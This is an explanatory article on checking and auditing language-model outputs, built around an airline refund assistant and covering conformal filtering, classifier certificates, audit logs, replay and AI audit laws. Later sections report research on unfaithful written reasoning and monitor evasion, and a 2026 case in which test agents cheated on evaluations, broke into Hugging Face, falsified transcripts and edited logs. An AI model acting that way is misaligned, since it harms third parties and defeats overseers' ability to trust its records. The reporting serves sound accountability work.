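Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three sets. Fewer than a third of the short biographies GPT-4 wrote contained no false claims. Filtering out about half of all claims raised this share to about 80 per cent. On mathematics problems, removing about 10 per cent of the steps raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

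The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly drew new calibration sets of 25 answers, the share of correct outputs varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An operator calibrates once, so the share they get may fall below the guaranteed level, though a larger calibration set reduces the variation.

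An average over all questions can also hide poor results on one topic. For example, 90 per cent of passengers might ask about ordinary refunds and 10 per cent about medical cases. If 95 per cent of the first group and only 45 per cent of the second get a fully correct letter, the overall rate is still 90 per cent. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found that filtered answers were much less reliable on subjects that training data probably cover poorly. That paper and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) both adapt the method to give a guarantee for each group of questions, but someone has to choose the groups in advance. A useful guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

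Filtering to a high guarantee also removes most of the text. On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues found that standard filtering with a 90 per cent guarantee kept only 24 per cent of the claims, and better scoring raised this to 39 per cent. They suggest letting the guaranteed probability vary instead, so that most answers keep at least 70 per cent of their claims and each is reported with an accurate probability. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent guarantee removed almost the whole answer, while a 63 per cent guarantee kept nearly all of it.

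Chen and colleagues point out that an empty answer counts as correct, and that filtering cannot add anything the model left out. Removing a claim can also change the effect of the others. If a letter says that a passenger may rebook and that she must do so by 30 June, and the filter removes only the deadline, the remaining claim is true, but she may miss the deadline and lose her ticket.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

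Exchangeability fails easily in practice. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, correctness fell below the guaranteed level, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guaranteed level, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

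*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studied conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions, where the method returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90 per cent of the time. The study kept the models and questions the same and changed only two settings: temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

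In one test with eight small models, the sets contained the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings didn't match, the average was 63.9 per cent and the worst result was 50.8 per cent. Doula and Mühlhäuser chose this case to show how large the effect can be, and in other combinations it was mild or even reversed. An operator can guard against this by calibrating separately for every setting it might use and applying the most cautious threshold, but this makes the sets larger and less informative.

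Guarantees for model judges depend on the same condition, as *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) acknowledges. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the concern to repeated use. A passenger who asks the same question three times and keeps the most favourable letter has not drawn one at random, so the 90 per cent figure no longer applies to that letter. In practice, an airline that updates its model every few months will keep needing newly labelled answers.

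### What a classifier certificate covers

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove how a classifier behaves instead of estimating it. The classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Its final layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, so the researchers could mark out a region and check whether the final layer flags every point in it.

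They built the region from the representations of 10,000 toxic texts, by drawing a tight box around the points. The final layer flags the whole box if it flags the lowest-scoring point. That point is a corner, because each number contributes to the sum separately and a higher sum always gives a higher score:

lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the weight for dimension i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper limits of the box in that dimension, and b is a constant. For example, suppose b is zero and the box has two dimensions. The first coordinate lies between 1 and 3 and has a weight of 2, and the second lies between −1 and 2 and has a weight of −1. The lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, which converts to a score of 0.5. If the threshold is 0.48, this one calculation proves that the final layer flags every point in the box.

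None of the boxes passed for any of the three classifiers, even when the researchers used several smaller boxes. This was partly because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so a box around them had to contain points that the classifier misses.

If a box had passed, the proof would have shown that the final layer flags every text whose representation falls inside it, but toxic texts can fall outside it. For the classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B, a box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23 of another 100. There is no certificate for types of harm absent from the original texts, such as privacy violations. The box can also contain harmless texts and points that no text produces. The researchers couldn't convert the failing points back into words, so they couldn't tell whether any letter would produce one.

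The proof also leaves out the layers that turn a text into its representation. Nobody can tell in advance which letters will have representations inside the box. Once a letter is written, the software can check whether it does, but it can also compute the letter's score directly.

The researchers also offer a weaker, probabilistic certificate. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold.

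| Classifier and threshold | Toxic texts caught, of 100 | Harmless texts flagged, of 100 | Fitted distribution above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

The thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80 caught all 100 toxic texts because the researchers set them low enough to do so. Llama-3.1-8B did best in the test, yet its certificate is weaker than that of GPT-2, which did worst. The percentages describe the fitted curves, which may fit badly. The researchers had too few texts to estimate how the numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B representation vary together, so they had to ignore this. At 0.13, BERT has a perfect certificate but raises false alarms on more than half of the harmless texts.

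### How many clean trials are enough

Without a proof about the whole system, the airline has to rely on testing. A clean test can't rule out failures, but it does put an upper limit on how often they happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

If a tester runs n conversations and finds no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand conversations without a failure support a limit of 0.3 per cent. A limit of one in a million requires about three million, and if even one of them fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total.

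A clean test record can be weak evidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally plausible before the test, then after a thousand clean conversations the chance that the next thousand will all be clean is only about 50 per cent.

Independent trials that match real use are hard to obtain in such numbers. An airline could produce three million test conversations by having a model rewrite 1,000 real ones 3,000 times each. But if failures among versions of the same conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the set would be equivalent to about 5,000 independent conversations under the formula for the effective number of judges. Using new conversations with real customers would avoid that problem, but at 1,000 conversations a day the test would take more than eight years, and the airline would have replaced the model long before then.

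The measurement also depends on reviewers recognising harmful letters. To show that no more than one in 20,000 letters is harmful, the airline needs 60,000 clean ones. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless letter in 1,000 as harmful, they will report about 60 false failures, and someone must recheck each one. Overlooking harmful letters is worse, because the result then looks clean. Average error rates also become unreliable against an adversary who adapts to the validator, because they come from inputs that were not chosen to defeat it.

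This limit was known long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the reliability required of the most critical software is often near or beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the discussions behind the paper began with requirements for fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in some safety-critical systems. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or more than 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

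Their argument is about what people can show, not how often the software fails. A program might well meet the requirement without anyone being able to confirm it. The same is true of an airline assistant that has never sent a harmful letter.

An airline's letters don't need to be as reliable as its aircraft, particularly if rules on the assistant's actions already limit the harm a bad letter can do. Amer and colleagues proved that some policies allow no perfect guard, but they note that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. They recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect state the error rate it tolerates, the conditions of use and the adversary it assumes. The airline could require, for example, that at most one in 20,000 letters to ordinary passengers contain a false promise. Sixty thousand letters without a false promise would support that claim for the current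 model, but not for its replacement or for passengers who try to obtain such a promise.

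## What an audit trail records and proves

Suppose the passenger who asked for a refund on 9 May writes again in August to complain that a voucher has not arrived. The assistant had promised her one for the full fare under the airline's medical policy. To deal with her complaint, the airline needs to know what the assistant wrote to her, what information it had and whether anybody approved the letter. It can learn this only from records made in May, not from an error rate measured over a million letters.

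### What a useful record holds

| Item | Example from 9 May | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and conversation | The airline's rules and the passenger's message | Whether the model had received the rule |
| Retrieved documents | Refund policy, version 12 | Whether any policy offered a voucher |
| Model and configuration version | Model release, prompt template, monitor rules | Which system to examine |
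| Sampling settings | Temperature and random seed | Whether anyone can repeat the run |
| Output | The full letter | What the airline promised |
| Tool calls and results | Request to cancel; ticket status "flown" | What the assistant tried to do |
| Validator verdicts | Monitor blocked the request; classifier passed the letter | Which safeguard missed the error |
| Human approvals | Employee 31 approved the letter at 10:43 | Who could have stopped it |

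The version numbers are easy to neglect. By August, the airline may have changed the model, the prompt and the refund policy. Without version numbers, its staff might judge a letter sent in May by the policy in force in August.

*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a design for systems that support official decisions. The design requires a similar list for every passage a model drafts: the versions of the model and prompt template, the identifiers of the retrieved documents and any changes people made. It stores these in PROV, a standard format for describing which people, activities and documents produced something, so an auditor can trace a decision back to its sources.

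### Keeping unsupported claims out of a decision

A log should keep everything, including the false promise. A decision record is narrower, because it contains only the claims an organisation officially relies on. In Moghaddam's design, a language model drafts the argument for a decision as a graph of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. A fixed program then admits the graph to the record only if it meets five conditions:

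- Every claim has a link to some evidence, or a label marking it as an assumption that a person must approve.
- All the evidence comes from approved sources.
- The argument includes every step the procedure requires.
- No claims contradict each other, unless the graph marks the conflict openly.
- Every passage from the model has its full history attached.

If the draft fails, the program lists the faults, and the model or a person corrects them.

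Requiring a link from each claim to a passage in an approved source could have stopped the voucher, because the airline has no medical policy to support "our medical policy entitles you to a voucher." But the model could link that claim to a paragraph about flights the airline cancelled. The draft would pass because the paragraph comes from an approved source, even though it has nothing to do with illness. The program checks that a link exists, and Moghaddam acknowledges that links alone do not guarantee correctness. An entailment model could estimate whether the passage supports the claim, but the result would again be an estimate. The paper supports the design only with worked examples, so nobody yet knows how many false claims would get through in practice.

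### A hash chain in three entries

The airline has a motive to alter its log, because the log records its assistant trying to refund a flight that had already been flown. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a strong function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

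The logging software computes each new digest from the new entry joined to the previous digest:

digest 1 = H(entry 1)

digest 2 = H(digest 1, entry 2)

digest 3 = H(digest 2, entry 3)

Real SHA-256 digests have 64 characters. The ones below are invented and have four.

| Entry | Input to the hash function | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passenger asks for a refund on ticket 385210 | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
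| 2. Model requests cancel_ticket for 385210 | 7c1e, entry 2 | b05a |
| 3. Monitor blocks the request: flight flown | b05a, entry 3 | 29f4 |

Suppose an employee changes "cancel_ticket" in entry 2 to "look_up_ticket" to hide the model's mistake. An auditor who recomputes the second digest gets e813, which does not match the stored b05a. The employee could replace b05a with e813, but then the third digest comes out as 60d7, which does not match the stored 29f4. If the employee replaces 29f4 too, the altered log passes every internal check.

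The auditor can still detect the change with a copy of the old final digest, 29f4. The airline therefore has to send its latest digest regularly to someone it does not control. Changes to entries made before a digest was sent can then be detected, but the airline can still secretly rewrite any entry made since the last one.

The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the passenger falsely claimed to be ill, or a bug recorded the wrong ticket number, the log preserves the false information. The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. If an employee issues a refund from a terminal that bypasses the logging software, the log has no entry for it and no gap for the auditor to find.

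The airline can reduce omissions from the log by making every call to the refund system pass through the logger. LEANGUARD, for example, records each approved call before sending it. The airline can also compare the log with a record that someone else keeps for another purpose. If its bank made 212 refund payments in May and the log contains 209, three are missing from the log.

Hashes can also protect auditors' verdicts. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which programs, language models and people each check a fragment of a model's written reasoning. Each auditor submits a hash of its vote and reveals the vote later, so it cannot change the vote after learning how others voted. A public ledger keeps the results. The design is meant to reach correct verdicts even if up to 30 per cent of participants are malicious, but the calculation treats honest auditors' errors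 as independent. Language models often make the same errors, and if these produce a wrong majority verdict, the ledger would preserve it as securely as a correct one.

### Running the model again

If the passenger's copy of the letter differs from the one in the log, the airline can try to replay the model's run. It loads the version of the model it used in May, enters the logged prompt, documents and tool results, and compares the new letter with the logged one. The tool results have to come from the log because the database has changed since May. An exact match is strong evidence that the model produced the logged letter.

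Replaying a run first requires reproducing the random draws that select each token. Computers generate these draws from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling. Even a model that always outputs the most likely token can give different answers to the same prompt.

The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the computer rounds down after each step, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model computes a huge number of these sums. If "refund" and "voucher" have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the letter depends on that word.

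The order of the additions changes because a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with the load on the server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025, quoted in Willison, 2025) identifies this varying load as the main cause. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the content of the other requests is irrelevant because only the grouping of the sums matters. The passenger's letter may therefore depend on how many other people were writing at the same moment, but not on what they wrote.

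This makes a failed replay hard to interpret, because somebody may have altered the log or the server may have been busier in May. Deterministic inference removes this ambiguity by fixing the order of the additions, but it slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that He's method produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced this to about 34 per cent. The slowdown depends on the model and hardware, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which SGLang's deterministic mode cut the throughput of Llama-3 models by up to 52 per cent. At that rate, the airline would need about twice as many processors for the same work.

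Operators can limit the overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch size and layout constant, so the standard software always adds numbers in the same order. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, then checks it and redoes the parts that differ, but only for requests that need to be repeatable, so the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of such requests. An airline might use this for letters about money but not for questions about the weather in Boston.

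An outside auditor who reruns the model may not get the same result, because results can also vary with the software and with the type and number of processors. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that gave identical results in one major part of the calculation on three generations of chips. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) examines programs that each repeat their own results exactly but produce different results from one another. The auditor may therefore need the airline's software as well as its model.

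### Proving which computation ran

Many airlines would rent their model from a company that keeps its weights secret, so an auditor could not run the model. A cryptographic proof of inference is meant for this case. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a code that ties the company to them without revealing them. It can then attach to an output a short proof that it came from running those weights on a given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole calculation. Such a proof would fill the gap in *CrossAudit*, whose ledger shows that an exchange took place but not which model answered.

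Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes to generate and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Newer systems may well be faster, but many commercial models are much larger. For now, proofs look more practical for a few disputed letters than for a million routine ones.

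Huang and colleagues note that existing proofs of this kind check the correctness of the computation but not the quality of its output. In the passenger's case, a flawless proof would show that the approved model, running on the approved prompt, offered her a voucher, but not that the policy behind the offer does not exist.

### What happened, who was responsible, and why

The log can establish most of what happened. It records the letter, the blocked cancellation and the classifier's output, and the hash chain protects these records from later changes.

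Responsibility is harder to establish. The log might show that someone using employee 31's login approved the letter four seconds after it appeared, but colleagues may share that login. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, is better evidence of identity, though someone may have borrowed the key. The timing suggests that nobody read the letter properly. The log can help people decide whether to blame the employee or the manager who assigned 300 letters an hour, but it cannot settle the question. Legal liability depends on further rules.

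The log can also help explain why the model made the promise. Suppose it shows that the document search returned nothing about illness. Staff could rerun the case with a complete list of the airline's policies in the prompt, and again with the passenger's illness left out. If the false promise consistently disappears in one version over many runs, they have found something that affects it. They still don't know how the model turned that input into a promise. Researchers can study the model's internal activations to try to find out, but most operators have only the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

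### Written reasoning as evidence

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the other cases, somebody reading the log would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

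Models can be inconsistent even without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. By their measure, this kind of rationalisation occurred in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

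Written reasoning is probably better evidence when the task is hard. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) reports that models had much more trouble hiding their aims when they could not do the task without writing out the steps.

These results may not carry over to newer models. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

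The airline can usually learn more from what the reasoning contains than from what it leaves out. If the model wrote "airlines normally have a medical policy, so I will mention it", staff have a lead they can test by replay. The illness may still have influenced the letter even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

A much larger case arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Three researchers later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000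 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

| Finding | How the researchers reached it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Searches of the records, and a language model that labelled transcripts | Labelling errors |
| The attack began on 11 July, after days of attempts to cheat on the tests | Times reconstructed from moments when agents saw a clock | A few times may be hours out |
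| About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal research model | Transcripts | Other models may have played a small part |
| Most agents wanted information about the tests' automated scorer | A language model's reading of 100 agents' reasoning | Nobody checked the labels carefully |

The investigators had to find out how much was missing from the records. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators checked which agents had written 15 messages about the attack, they found only three in that set. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and identified a likely author for another six. METR concludes that the final records covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The airline's comparison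 with its bank also uses one record to find gaps in another.

Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so those transcripts showed a command or result other than the real one. A hash chain would not have exposed this, because the entries were already false when the software recorded them. The investigators missed these entries in an early search for deception and found them only in follow-up work. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

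Agents also edited log files within their reach. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's systems recorded separately. Operators of other agents can take the same precaution by keeping the official record where the agent cannot write to it.

The evidence about motive is less direct. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour and label every motive they expressed. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

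This conclusion assumes that the agents wrote down their actual reasons for acting and that the labels are right. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the incident, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

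The agents' behaviour gives the conclusion some independent support. They had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, so they had little reason to steal them. According to their written reasoning, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way, though METR understands that OpenAI had no such check in place. Their actions fit this belief, which offers an explanation for why they kept looking for something else when they had the right answers. An investigator with only a list of actions would have struggled to explain that search.

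The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need records of both the training and the incident.

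### Repairs without an explanation

Schliesser (2026) argues in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* that opacity makes failures less instructive. After an air crash, investigators use the wreckage and flight recorder to trace the cause, and engineers use what they learn to prevent another crash. With a language model, investigators can often establish how an output contributed to a disaster, but they may never be confident which instructions or internal states produced that output. He adds that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost.

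A good log preserves what went into the model and what came out, but investigators cannot learn from it what the recorded steps inside the model meant. One objection to Schliesser is that people can often repair a system without that knowledge. His own essay gives this objection some support by quoting George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures. Discussing aircraft accidents, Smith observes that being unable to rule out a factor can be reason enough to protect against it in future.

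The airline can do the same. It does not know why the model requested the cancellation, but a monitor can block refunds on flown flights without that information. The airline could also hold back any letter about vouchers that names a policy missing from its list.

Written reasoning can also help an operator find a fix. A reader commenting on Schliesser's essay describes a safety classifier that accepted stories with an implied attraction between the characters. Its written reasoning included both the attraction and the point that the instructions asked only about explicit sex. An operator who wants to exclude such stories can rewrite the instructions and test the classifier on logged and new cases. If it catches them, it matters little whether the reasoning accurately described how the classifier reached its earlier decisions.

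Knowing the cause of a fault does not guarantee a repair either. Another reader cites a hiring tool that Amazon trained on its staff's CVs and later performance, which learned to mark down applicants whose CVs contained terms associated with women. By this reader's account, Amazon had a good idea which data were responsible, but abandoned the tool after repeated retraining failed to remove the fault.

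Schliesser's argument is stronger for related failures. If investigators trace a crash to a cracked turbine blade, every airline can inspect the engines that contain that type of blade. An airline that blocks letters naming unknown policies has no similar list of what else to check. The tendency that produced the medical policy might next produce an invented deadline or baggage allowance, which the airline would discover only through further tests or the next complaint.

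## Auditors, record-keeping laws and liability

The airline learned of the invented medical policy from a passenger's complaint. Courts, regulators, insurers and auditors deal with such failures from outside the company and usually know even less about the model than the airline does, but they can still reduce harm. A court can hold the airline liable for its assistant's letters and make it compensate the passenger for the loss. A regulator can demand evidence before a system goes into use and order corrections afterwards.

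Shifting losses from passengers to the airline changes which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose, with invented figures, that the airline's assistant sends 50 letters a year containing a false promise, and that each one costs the passenger who relies on it $400. For $5,000 a year, the airline could run a check on policy names that stops 40 of these letters. The check saves the airline nothing if passengers bear their own losses, and $16,000 a year if the airline has to compensate them all. But if only one passenger in ten makes a claim, it saves only $1,600, and an airline that considers only its own costs will not buy it.

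### Who pays for a false promise

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia awarded a customer damages for negligent misrepresentation after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information. He had bought tickets after his grandmother died, and the chatbot had told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The policy on another page of the airline's website did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal, which did not learn how the chatbot worked, rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

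*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, puts the refund at only US$482, plus legal costs. But it reports that the airline also lost public trust and took its chatbot out of service.

Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so an airline's safeguards and logs could be evidence for or against it. Whether the reader relied on the statement can also matter. In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host who ChatGPT had falsely said was accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the statement had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors.

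Courts have also penalised professionals who pass on information a model made up. Among the cases Popchanovska and colleagues list, two lawyers paid $5,000 over a case with six invented citations, and a California law firm paid $31,000. The lawyers could have prevented these errors by spending minutes looking up the citations, but a passenger has no such way to check whether the airline has a medical policy.

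The airline may try to pass its risk on to an insurer. Insurers base their prices on past losses, but generative models have a short record, and companies keep replacing the models. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An airline whose policy contains such an exclusion has to pay for false promises itself. This gives it more reason to prevent them, but its customers depend on its ability to pay.

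Other insurers attach conditions to their cover. Under policies that the start-up Armilla arranged with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, a payout depends on whether the AI tool performed worse than it did in an initial assessment. To judge this, the insurer needs a reliable measure of performance but not an explanation of the model. It is too early to know whether such terms make chatbots more accurate.

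### What an auditor examines

An audit may find a fault before it harms anyone, whereas liability begins with a harm. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, distinguish audits of the organisation that develops a model, of the model itself and of the applications that other companies build on it.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What a good result can mean |
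|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Procedures, incentives and division of responsibility | Staff, premises and internal documents, sometimes training data | The developer has suitable procedures and follows them |
| Model | Performance, robustness and leakage of training data, before release | The model and its training data | The model did well on the chosen tests |
| Application | The purpose of a product and its effects on people | Usually the same as a customer's, sometimes also input data | The product was lawful and worked acceptably in the cases examined |

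If the airline rents its model, the first two audits concern the developer and only the third concerns the airline. An auditor who tests the model before release has no reason to ask about the airline's medical policy. An application auditor could find the invented policy by comparing a sample of letters with the airline's actual rules.

An auditor with more access does not necessarily learn more about outputs. A governance auditor may read every internal memo without seeing any letters to passengers. A model auditor with access to the weights still has to rely on tests, with their usual limits.

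Auditors also need something to compare the system with. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which use a fixed standard, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. They recommend compliance audits mainly for applications, because nobody can write a standard that covers everything people might do with a general-purpose model. They also warn that once many auditors adopt the same measure, companies may learn to score well on it without making their systems safer.

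Auditors from a company's own staff know where to look, but managers can ignore their findings and outsiders may not trust them. A private audit firm is more independent but depends on its clients for business, which creates a risk of collusion. A government agency or an organisation funded by the whole industry would depend less on any one company, although Mökander and colleagues think private firms have more incentive to keep up with the technology.

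### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it reaches the market and supervise its operation. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, a log of each use can show which inputs cause unwanted behaviour and whether the system's behaviour is drifting.

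The article mostly lets the provider decide what to log. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 of the act, as adopted in 2024, require the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would have been enough for the passenger who complained in August about a letter from May. If she had sued a year later, the airline might have lawfully deleted the log.

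In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The airline's refund assistant probably belongs to neither group, but a program that ranks the airline's job applicants would belong to the first.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises how companies usually keep such logs. They tend to record inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors, but the paper argues that when people and AI systems share the work, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. The airline's log shows that employee 31 approved the voucher letter, but not whether that employee knew that checking promises was part of the job.

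### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further for the largest developers with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Its audit duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

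From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the earlier laws in California and New York do not require this.

The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read this material on its premises without copying it or taking notes. The auditor's signed report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

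This is a governance audit, in the terms of Mökander and colleagues. The auditor compares the company's conduct with its published framework and the act's other requirements. The act does not require the auditor to test the model or explain its answers.

The act also requires some evidence about outcomes. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few incidents meet the definition. If an incident like July's break-in at Hugging Face caused no death or injury and less than $1 billion in damage, it would probably count only if the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' falsified transcripts might support such a finding, but lawyers could dispute at length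 whether the deception materially increased that risk.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that private individuals cannot sue under the act, so it does not help injured people recover their losses.

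### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws concerning auditors in September 2026. Under the first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), a state agency will select and regulate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the first steps. The scheme is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill.

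An early draft of the law gave developers a strong reason to take part. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The official summary of the final law does not include this presumption. Without it, developers gain less from an assessment, but a careless assessor also cannot give them that legal protection.

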